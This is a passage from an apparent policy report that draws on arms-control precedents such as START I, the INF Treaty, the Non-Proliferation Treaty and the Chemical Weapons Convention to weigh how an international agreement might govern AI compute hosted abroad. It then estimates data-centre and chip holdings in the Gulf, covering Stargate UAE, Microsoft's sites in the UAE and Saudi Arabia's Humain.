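The closest analogy for compute is a short rental. A firm would have to report the rental only if the job passed a certain size or length, and it might split the job into smaller ones to avoid reporting.

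### Trident missiles for Britain

A country could easily evade a ban on foreign basing if it could give its missiles to an ally. In the First Agreed Statement, the two governments therefore promised not to transfer to third states any arms that START I limited. The statement exempts "patterns of cooperation" that existed when they signed, including obligations to supply weapons. The exemption also applies to Article XVI, which barred either party from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty.

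The wording applies to both sides, but the only cooperation it protected was between the United States and Britain. The United States had agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Trident II missiles to replace its ageing Polaris missiles. According to the American commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, it had also promised continuing support, including opening its test ranges to British submarines and storing and preparing all undeployed British missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia. Without the exemption, START I would have disrupted the weapons programme of a country that was not a party to it.

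The exemption created a risk for Moscow, because the United States could reduce its own force to the treaty's limits while helping Britain build a larger one. Soviet negotiators tried to limit the exemption to the Trident II and, when that failed, to submarine-launched missiles in general. The United States rejected both versions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American statement given to Moscow on 29 July 1991 described the cooperation as help with maintaining and modernising Britain's independent deterrent. It said this cooperation "currently" included the sale of the Trident II, wording that left room for a different weapon later.

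The United States did offer the Soviet Union some assurances. It had explained the sale and the supporting arrangements in a formal statement in December 1989. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator added that the United States would treat any ICBM or SLBM launched from American soil as an American missile, subject to all the treaty's requirements, including its warhead limits. This would have prevented the United States from testing a missile on its own territory with more warheads than the treaty allowed and calling it British. Launches of British missiles from British submarines were a matter for Britain alone. The chief Soviet negotiator replied that his government was satisfied.

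The United States also gave an assurance about the size of the British force. Its statement of 29 July, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), endorsed a remark by Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, that this force would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable" to the Soviet and American ones. Neither Hurd nor the Americans gave a number. A number would have amounted to a limit on British forces, and the United States had insisted throughout that START did not apply to them.

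The Soviet Union responded by warning that it would consider itself entitled to withdraw if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance. Moscow would at least have known about the transfers, because the treaty's notification rules covered arms supplied under existing cooperation, according to the American commentary at the Federation of American Scientists. But withdrawal is a drastic response to a few extra missiles, so the threat would have been credible only if the British force had grown a great deal.

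The Soviet Union declared separately that it had no cooperation of this kind. Its diplomats forgot to deliver the statement at the final meeting in July and handed it over in September. According to the American commentary, the declaration meant that START I prohibited the Soviet Union from starting any such cooperation. The rule was worded identically for both countries, but it gave the United States a lasting advantage because only the United States had a supply arrangement in place when the treaty was signed.

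A compute agreement could similarly exempt cloud contracts that existed when it was signed, or the supply of chips to a named ally. The parties would then have to decide how much the existing contracts could expand.

### Questions without inspections

START I allowed 12 types of on-site inspection and required roughly 60 types of notification, according to a White House fact sheet. None of these provisions gave either country a right to inspect sites in a third country. Soviet negotiators had insisted on some right to inspect American forces abroad. Baker refused when he met Bessmertnykh's predecessor, Eduard Shevardnadze, in New York in 1990, and again in his letter.

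Moscow instead got a duty to consult, in part (c) of the Eighth Agreed Statement. If a concern arose about a foreign deployment, the two governments had to discuss it and, if necessary, exchange information to resolve it. They could do this through diplomats or in the *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, which handled disputes about the treaty. They did "not rule out the possibility" that clarification might in certain cases include inspections or visits. According to the American commentary, a visit could take place outside national territory, but the treaty gave neither side a right to one. Baker's letter and Bessmertnykh's reply both quoted the paragraph.

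Suppose a Soviet satellite had photographed B-52s at a Spanish airfield for six weeks and Moscow had received no notice. Moscow could have asked the American embassy for an explanation or raised the matter in the commission. Washington would have had to discuss it, and might have supplied the date of arrival or pointed out that the later photographs showed different aircraft. If Moscow still had doubts, it could have asked for a visit, but either Washington or Spain could have declined.

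This arrangement had a weakness, since any breach of the basing ban would have taken place on foreign soil, where the other side had no right to inspect. Inspections at home partly made up for this. Every strategic weapon belonged to a listed base, so a bomber or submarine that had relocated abroad would have been missing from a place that inspectors could visit. Heavy bombers and missile submarines are also large enough for satellites to see in the open.

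The United States probably had two reasons for refusing inspections of its bases abroad. A treaty with the Soviet Union could not oblige Spain or Britain to admit inspectors. Most American installations abroad also served forces that START I did not limit, and Soviet inspectors looking for strategic weapons could have learned a good deal about those forces. The second reason was probably stronger, because the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated ground-launched missiles of shorter range, had already provided for inspections on allied territory.

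The equivalent for compute would be a duty to answer questions about a foreign cluster without having to open it for inspection. Satellite photographs would help much less than they do for weapons, because they cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing.

### Weapons outside the strategic treaties

These rules applied only to weapons that the strategic treaties covered. The F-111s that had worried Kissinger in 1970 were still in England two decades later, and START I did not restrict them. Their withdrawal was a unilateral decision. According to Hansard, the British government said in the same announcement that dealt with Holy Loch that the F-111s at Upper Heyford and Lakenheath would return to the United States. Some would come back for perhaps six weeks each year to train, and they would return to British bases in a crisis or war, when Moscow would have most reason to worry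 about them.

The treaties also left a gap for nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which can carry them close to any coast without a foreign base. The Soviet Union wanted to include these missiles in START I. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic and that no one could verify a limit. The two governments instead made political declarations that neither would deploy more than 880 with a range above 600 kilometres, which was more than the United States had or planned to have. The Soviet Union also repeated its 1979 promise not to give the Backfire bomber intercontinental range and agreed to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy.

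The compute equivalent is a cluster below an agreement's size threshold. A firm could build many such clusters anywhere, even if together they had the capacity of a large one.

The most recent foreign nuclear deployment outside the strategic treaties is in Belarus. The country inherited a small part of the Soviet strategic force, as the Naval Submarine League notes, and the last of those missiles went back to Russia in November 1996. In February 2022 Belarus removed the commitment to be a nuclear-free zone from its constitution. Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station *tactical* nuclear weapons there, which are meant for use at shorter range than strategic ones. Russia had already supplied Belarus with Iskander launchers, whose missiles fly up to about 500 kilometres, and had helped adapt Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs.

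Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived in Belarus, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the deliveries were complete. Russia says it keeps control of the warheads and compares the arrangement to the American nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, which the strategic treaties did not cover either. No arms control treaty gives NATO countries the right to check whether the warheads are in Belarus, and satellites can photograph a guarded depot but not its contents.

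Russia then added a weapon with a much longer range, the Oreshnik, a mobile ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Lukashenko announced its arrival in December 2025, and on 30 December the Russian defence ministry said it had entered service in Belarus. Russia describes the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, which puts it below the 5,500 kilometres at which New START began to count land-based missiles. The INF Treaty banned missiles of this range until it ended in 2019.

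Lukashenko had publicly asked for the Oreshnik a year earlier, as a guarantee of his country's security. Basing an ICBM at the same Belarusian site would have violated New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. No US-Russian treaty has prohibited this since.

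## Who answered to inspectors for weapons on another state's soil?

START I gave neither side a right to inspect the other's bases abroad. But when the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, Soviet inspectors had been visiting American bases in Western Europe for three years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hundreds of these missiles were in countries that had not signed the treaty, so the inspectors needed those countries' permission to enter.

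The Lisbon Protocol of 1992, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention differed on who owed a duty to the inspectors, who let them in and what happened if a host refused.

### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* lists 429 American missiles in operational units, all in Western Europe. West Germany had 182, Britain 119, Italy 108 and Belgium 20, while the Netherlands had a base but no missiles. The Soviet Union had 107 missiles in East Germany and 39 in Czechoslovakia, and kept the rest at home. The United States therefore needed its allies' consent to open any of its deployed missiles to inspection.

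The Soviet Union wanted a multilateral treaty, which would also have bound West Germany to scrap its own missiles, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one. As a result, Richter points out, only the two superpowers were legally responsible for carrying it out, and they had to make separate agreements with the countries where the missiles stood, which the treaty calls *basing countries*.

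The United States signed its agreement with the five Western hosts in Brussels on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty. Under the *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991), the United States "remains fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for meeting the treaty's requirements at American facilities in the host countries. The hosts agreed to admit and help the inspectors but accepted no other duties under the treaty. They kept the right to enforce their own laws except where the agreement provided otherwise.

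Each host also exchanged diplomatic notes with Moscow. In the British notes, which are in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, offered the Soviet Union inspection rights if it undertook to follow the inspection rules strictly in Britain and British airspace. The Soviet ambassador gave the undertaking the same day. Both notes left the two superpowers' "exclusive obligations" towards each other unchanged, so Britain had promised Moscow access for inspectors but not the removal of the missiles.

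Britain's agreement with Washington alone would have left it without any direct promise from the Soviet Union. David Mellor, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government wanted both agreements "to safeguard our sovereignty and security", according to Hansard. The Belgian government submitted its own pair of agreements to parliament for approval, according to a memorandum from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives.

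The arrangements in the East mirrored these. According to The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the United States exchanged notes with East Germany on 23 December 1987 and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January 1988. Both countries agreed to admit American inspectors, and the United States promised to respect their laws.

### An inspection, step by step

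Suppose that a Soviet team wanted to inspect Comiso, the American cruise missile base in Sicily. The visit would have gone roughly like this:

1. Well before any visit, Moscow gave Washington a list of proposed inspectors, and Washington passed it to Rome. Italy had 15 days to object to anyone who had committed a crime in Italy or the United States, or whom either country had expelled. It had 25 days from receiving the list to issue visas.
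2. Moscow notified Washington that a team was coming. Washington immediately gave Italy the names, the arrival time and the flight plan, and Italy had 90 minutes to approve the flight.
3. The team landed at Ciampino airport in Rome, where American escorts met it. Italy could nominate some of the escorts. Italian and American officials could examine the team's equipment together and impound anything that had no use in the inspection.
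4. The team named Comiso as its destination. The Americans had to tell Italy at least an hour before the team left the airport. Italy chose the route, but the team had to reach the base within nine hours of naming it.
5. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or for 32 if the Americans agreed. Afterwards the United States had to tell Italy that the inspection was over and, if Italy asked, brief it on what had happened.

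Italy's role was to provide visas, airspace and road access to the base. The Soviet Union notified the United States, and the United States notified Italy, which might learn the name of the site only an hour before the inspectors set off. One hour after the team named the site, the United States could no longer remove missiles from it, so warning Italy earlier could have allowed leaks.

The United States also needed its own staff in the host countries. The Defense Department set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in early 1988, with an expected staff of up to 400 and a budget of more than $120 million a year (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). Its office in Frankfurt could send escorts to any of the five Western hosts.

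Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American sites open to inspection. Richter counts 133 and 34, perhaps because he includes production plants that were exempt from ordinary inspections. By his count, 12 of the American sites were in Europe. A parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Nuclear bases inspection* confirmed that only the American facilities at Greenham Common and Molesworth were open to inspectors in Britain.

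After an initial round of visits to check the declared numbers, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Neither side could make more than half of a year's inspections in any one host country. This kept the Soviet Union from making all its inspections in West Germany, which had the most American missiles. The Federation of American Scientists gives a running total since July 1988 of 452 inspections by American teams and 270 foreign teams escorted at American sites in the United States and Western Europe.

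### What a host could refuse

A host could turn away an inspector with a criminal record or have one removed for breaking the rules during a visit, but it had no right to refuse an inspection altogether. If Italy had closed the road to Comiso, it would have broken its promises to both Washington and Moscow, but the United States would still have had to answer to Moscow for the missed inspection. Moscow could have complained in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body, where Italy had no seat. It could also have withdrawn from the treaty on six months' notice. Neither the Brussels agreement nor the British notes set a penalty for a host that refused. Washington would probably have had to press Italy in private.

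The hosts had some protection against Washington too. The United States promised to get their express agreement before proposing or accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. It also promised to use its rights under the treaty to protect their rights if they asked. Turkey had no comparable say when Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over the Jupiter missiles in 1962.

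Two features of the INF Treaty made these agreements easier to write than agreements about AI clusters would be. Neither side could add or relocate missile bases, so the United States needed consent from five governments once and would not have to seek it from others later. Firms keep building data centres in new countries, so an inspection system for compute would need consent from each new host. The missiles were also due to be destroyed, so hosts had to accept inspectors for only thirteen years. A government that has paid for a data centre may expect to keep it for much longer.

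The treaty also covered only missiles that belonged to the two superpowers. West Germany's Pershing IA missiles could carry American warheads but fell outside the treaty because West Germany owned them. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria also had shorter-range missiles of Soviet types. According to Richter, the five allied states destroyed such missiles between 1991 and 2002 by their own decisions, without INF inspections. American inspectors could therefore examine the Soviet army's missiles in East Germany but not those of the East German army. A compute agreement that assigned responsibility by ownership would have the same gap wherever a local company owned the chips and a foreign developer used them.

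### Four successors to one treaty

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, some of its home bases became bases on foreign soil. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists six successor states with sites open to INF inspections: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had only one site each and, with the agreement of the others, did not attend meetings of the treaty's commission or take part in inspections.

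START I was a harder case, because the weapons it limited were still in service. Ukraine had 176 ICBMs and about 44 heavy bombers. Kazakhstan had 104 ICBMs, all of the heaviest Soviet type, and 40 heavy bombers. Belarus had 81 ICBMs on mobile launchers. Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil, more nuclear weapons than Britain, France and China had combined. But its government could not fire them, because a joint command in Moscow still held the launch controls.

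The parties could have copied the INF model, with Russia as the responsible owner and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as hosts that consented to inspections. But this would have conflicted with START I's basing ban and conceded Russia's claim to the weapons while Ukraine was still contesting it. For Washington, treating all four as equal nuclear powers would have been worse, because it wanted only one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union.

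The Lisbon Protocol separated duties under START I from the right to keep nuclear weapons. All four successor states took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their presidents committed their countries to eliminating all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years of START I's entry into force.

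Because the protocol treated the territory of the four states as one, a missile could travel from Kazakhstan to Russia without breaking either the basing ban or the ban on giving strategic arms to third states. But each state had to apply the inspection rules on its own soil and connect American inspectors with the US embassy in its own capital, so an American team at a missile base in Ukraine dealt with the Ukrainian government.

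The protocol was much vaguer about who had to reduce what. START I's ceilings now applied to the four successors jointly, and the protocol left them to divide the reductions among themselves. Ukraine could have kept many of its weapons under the joint ceiling if Russia had cut more of its own. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament tried something close to this when it ratified START I on the condition that Ukraine would eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. It also declared that the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind the country.

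The United States and Russia rejected these conditions. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and security assurances. The Ukrainian parliament dropped its conditions the next month, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that autumn. START I finally entered into force that December. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine in June 1996, some months before the last missiles left Belarus.

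Each successor state consented to inspections as a party to START I, so one that refused them would itself have violated the treaty. It is less clear whether Russia would have been responsible for a refusal by Ukraine, because the protocol gave the old Soviet obligations to all four states without settling whether each was liable for the others. Still, this arrangement was stronger than the INF agreements, under which Italy could have blocked inspectors without violating the INF Treaty itself. But it required the host states to become parties, and the United States and Russia had to offer Ukraine a lot in return for doing so.

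### Nuclear material under a state's control anywhere

When Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they accepted another set of inspectors. Article III of the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member without nuclear weapons to reach an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency then applies *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to bombs. The state reports its uranium and plutonium holdings to the agency, and inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras.

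Article III applies to peaceful nuclear activities within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". The last category would cover a uranium enrichment plant that a country without nuclear weapons ran on another country's soil. The country running the plant would have to accept safeguards on the material there, just as it did at home.

The formula settles which state owes the duty, but it does not give inspectors access to the host's territory. If the host has its own safeguards agreement, this causes little difficulty, because the agency can already inspect peaceful nuclear material there. If the host is outside the treaty, the state that controls the plant must get the host's permission, and Article III provides no procedure for this. That gap has mattered little in practice, since almost every country belongs to the treaty.

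In practice, most safeguards depend on where a plant is. The enrichment company Urenco, for example, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German energy companies, and it has plants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Inspectors go to its plant at Almelo because the plant is in the Netherlands, regardless of who owns the company. Article III does not require Britain and the United States, as recognised nuclear powers, to accept safeguards, but both have voluntarily agreed to let the agency inspect some civilian plants.

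The agency's standard agreement also covers material in transit between countries. The exporting state remains responsible for the material until the importing state takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival. A country that the shipment only crosses does not become responsible for it. If both states follow the rule, every consignment of uranium remains accounted for during transit. A system for tracking chips could use a similar rule to assign each shipment to a country.

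A state can reject particular inspectors, as the INF hosts could. If it refuses access to material or places that the agency needs to see, the agency's Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. This happened in 1993, after North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste and announced that it would leave the treaty. The refusal led to years of negotiation, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An international body makes it easier to establish that a state has refused access, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in either.

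Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never given anyone a right to inspect nuclear weapons based abroad. It covers peaceful nuclear activities in countries without nuclear weapons of their own, so it doesn't apply to the American bombs in Germany or the Russian warheads in Belarus.

### Chemical weapons, host states and citizens abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, deals with foreign soil in more detail than any of the other agreements. A member must destroy the chemical weapons it owns, wherever they are, and any in places under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. If one member owned shells in a depot on another's territory, both might therefore have to answer for them.

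The convention has a separate rule for weapons that a state left behind in another member's country. Japan's army abandoned large numbers of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War, many of them buried in the north-east. Under the convention, Japan has to supply the money, experts and equipment to destroy them, and China has to cooperate. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the work. Destruction began in 2010 and has taken much longer than either government planned, but neither disputes that Japan has to pay.

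The annex on verification defines a *host state* as one whose territory contains facilities of another state that are subject to inspection. It distinguishes three situations:

- If both states are members, the one with the facility has the duties of an inspected state, and the host must help the inspectors reach the site and do their work.
- If the host is not a member, the state with the facility must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in. If Germany had a facility in Egypt, which has never joined, Germany would have to persuade Egypt to accept inspectors. If Egypt still refused, Germany would have to demonstrate that it had done everything necessary.
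- If a state outside the convention controls a place on a member's territory, the member must take all necessary measures to secure access. Put an Egyptian facility in Germany, and Germany would again have to explain a failure.

The second rule is less strict than the INF agreements, under which the United States remained fully responsible whatever its hosts did. It is probably also more realistic, since a state may have no means of making another government admit inspectors. But a state that wants to hide something could put the facility in a country that dislikes inspections, make token requests for access, and cite those requests in its defence. The OPCW would then have to judge whether the effort was sincere.

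A member that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection* of any place on the other's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The suspected member has no right to refuse, although it can protect secrets, such as by covering equipment or restricting the team to certain rooms. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well one would work at a foreign-run site.

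The Chemical Weapons Convention puts some pressure on countries outside it by restricting trade. Its members may not supply those countries with the chemicals of greatest concern or, since 2000, with a second group that includes some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. A country that refuses inspectors by staying out therefore loses access to some chemicals. A compute agreement could restrict chip exports in the same way if the main suppliers joined it.

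### Which rules cover private firms?

A few governments owned all the missiles that START I and the INF Treaty limited, so neither treaty needed a rule for a private company that ran a missile base. The closest case was the Hercules company's plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors to live near the plant and watch its gates around the clock for up to 13 years. The American government owed the Soviet Union this access and had to make sure the company complied.

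The other two agreements deal with industries in which private ownership is normal. Here are the four side by side:

| | Who owed the duty | Who consented to entry | If the host refused | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and basing-country agreements | The superpower that owned the missiles | The host, through separate agreements | The owner still had to answer; no set penalty for the host | Only missile plants in the two superpowers |
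| START I with the Lisbon Protocol | All four Soviet successors | Each successor, as a party | The host itself broke the treaty | No rule for private owners |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III | The non-nuclear state with the material on its territory or under its control | That state; a foreign host separately | The IAEA could report a state in breach to the Security Council | Covered through the state where they operate |
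| Chemical Weapons Convention | The state that owns or controls the weapons or facility | Members by joining; other hosts separately | The state with the facility must show that it took all necessary measures | Covered at home; individual citizens also covered abroad |

Safeguards under Article III reach private companies indirectly. A private reactor in Japan is open to inspection because Japan has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. That commitment may not cover a Japanese company's reactor in another country. The treaty refers to control by the state, and a company's nationality is probably not enough to put its foreign plant under its government's control.

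Safeguards also concentrate on nuclear material and can miss firms that handle only equipment. In the early 2000s a Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme, ordered by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network. The parts contained no uranium, so they did not appear in any safeguards account. In April 2004, after the network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw help to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control exports of related goods.

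The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the four that directly requires governments to regulate private parties. Members must declare chemical plants above certain thresholds and open many of them to routine inspection, including plants that make ordinary commercial products. They must also make it a crime for any person or company on their territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. This part of the convention would be the most useful model for AI compute, because most of the machines belong to companies and serve several purposes.

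The convention is narrower about conduct abroad. It requires a member to extend its criminal law to its citizens anywhere in the world, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Germany would have to make a German chemist punishable for helping to make nerve gas in Egypt, but would not have to make the chemist's German employer punishable for the same work.

Some governments have gone further on their own. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 applies to companies incorporated in Britain even when they act abroad. But a subsidiary that a British company set up under Egyptian law would not be a British company, so prosecutors would need evidence against the parent company or British citizens who took part.

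## How much AI compute do firms hold abroad, and who controls it in the Gulf?

By the best available estimate, American companies operate roughly half of the data-centre capacity outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a study of 775 data-centre projects in other countries, puts the American share at 48 per cent. The study weights each project by the money invested in it, because few operators publish how many chips they have. Some of that money pays for ordinary storage and web hosting, so the American share of AI compute alone could be quite different. Nobody seems to have published a count of each country's offshore compute in H100-equivalents, which a treaty would need.

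Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the question of who has compute into three: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. Their data cover nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 *cloud regions*, which are groups of large, connected data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, spread across 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them.

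A count of regions shows where customers can rent AI chips, but not how many chips each region has. A region with a few hundred old chips counts the same as one with 100,000 new ones, and the count leaves out clusters that developers build for their own use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large clusters, estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the exact shares are uncertain, but most AI compute is probably in these two countries.

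By these measures, the Gulf states were still minor hosts in 2025. Data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) drew a combined average of about 340 megawatts that year. The campus the UAE is planning with American companies would draw up to 5,000 megawatts.

### Why firms build abroad

Electricity is a large part of the reason. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and a new AI campus can wait years for power. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

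The UAE doesn't have much spare power either. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres took about 3. One gigawatt of AI chips running at full load for a year would use almost 9, and the full five-gigawatt campus would add a quarter to national demand. The UAE's advantage is speed, because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer has to arrange them with separate companies and regulators. The Emirati state-backed companies are building a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra for data centres. They have also arranged the financing for a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, that should deliver another gigawatt day and night.

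Gulf governments also help pay for AI infrastructure. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to provide up to $667 million for the chips and power supply of Humain, the kingdom's AI company, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Foreign companies invest in the region too, with Microsoft committing $15.2 billion to the UAE between 2023 and the end of the decade.

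Developers and hosts also often cite proximity to customers as a reason to build in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, says the UAE can serve about four billion people with a delay of less than 100 milliseconds, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*. Proximity is a weaker reason than it sounds, because someone who waits several seconds for a model's answer will hardly notice another tenth of a second. A better reason is that some customers want to keep their data inside their own country. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, plans to open a group of data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of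 2026 for businesses that want to run their software there, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

American export rules stop Chinese developers from buying the best chips for use at home, so some of them rent those chips in Southeast Asia.

### Megawatts and chips in the Gulf

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, though people often confuse the two. Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for the five-gigawatt, 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

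The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In August an executive at Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings about a year after the project was announced and were installing equipment inside. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that all later phases were still only plans. Xiao had been more optimistic in February, saying that by the summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter.

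An AI limit would probably count chips, and so far the chip numbers are much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 the American government authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This number is ambiguous because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two AI processors, but people also use it loosely for one processor. Each processor is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training, so each approval covered either about 88,000 or about 175,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty that copied the wording would have the same ambiguity.

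For its next order, Humain is installing about 6,000 of these processors in a system that draws 14 megawatts. At that rate, the chips approved for G42 would draw between 80 and 160 megawatts, which is less than the capacity of Stargate UAE's first two buildings. The rest of the chips would have to come in under later licences or licences that the American partners hold.

The first batch of advanced American AI chips reached the UAE by May 2026, according to Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*). He expected more deliveries within months but did not give a number. G42 also intends to use processors from the American company Cerebras, each made from an entire silicon wafer. Xiao claims the latest Cerebras processor has about 40 times as many transistors as an ordinary AI chip.

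Microsoft is more open about its numbers, which it gives in A100-equivalents. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as the H100. According to Microsoft, by November 2025 it had 21,500 A100-equivalents in the UAE, from a mixture of chips, and a new licence to ship 60,400 more as GB300s. Together these come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reports that the new chips would go into Microsoft's own data centres in the UAE. Also in November, Microsoft and G42 announced a further 200 megawatts of capacity, which Khazna would supply.

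Of the three, Humain has the widest gap between the computing capacity it plans and what it has. It aims for about 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, and its target for 2027 alone is now 1.7 gigawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The Arabic business magazine Amwal reports that Humain planned in November 2025 to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia processors within three years, and that a first shipment arrived soon afterwards.

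In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a new agreement for about 27,000 processors drawing 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). That is a twentieth of the 2027 target. Only the first 14 megawatts were due by the end of the year. The other 70 should follow from the middle of 2027 and still depend on final contracts.

In August, Humain switched on a cluster of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Up to a gigawatt of AMD equipment is planned by 2030. Humain also runs a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 processors for Saudi government bodies and companies, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. It is hard to say how many megawatts the systems now in use add up to.

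### Owners, operators and tenants

The three projects divide the roles differently:

| | Buildings | Chips | Operator | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, through Khazna | G42 has a licence to buy some; the full split is unclear | OpenAI and Oracle, with G42 | OpenAI, large American cloud companies, approved cloud providers |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft, with added capacity from Khazna | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |
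| Humain | Humain, or partners such as DataVolt | Humain at its own sites; partners at some others | Humain, or partners such as AWS | Saudi agencies, Adobe; later Nebius, xAI and an unnamed American client |

It is also unclear who holds title to the land under Stargate UAE, which was empty desert when G42 picked it in June 2025.

On the three measures that Hawkins and his colleagues use, Stargate UAE is Emirati by territory and at least partly by ownership, but American by its chips. Microsoft's sites are Emirati only by territory. None of the measures covers a cluster's tenant, which for Stargate UAE was OpenAI.

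AI firms in the Gulf have closer ownership ties to the state than those in the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owned all of Humain until 1 November 2026, when the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco took 49 per cent. If Humain broke an agreement on compute, the Saudi government could hardly claim that a private firm had acted without its knowledge, though the US government could more plausibly claim this about Oracle.

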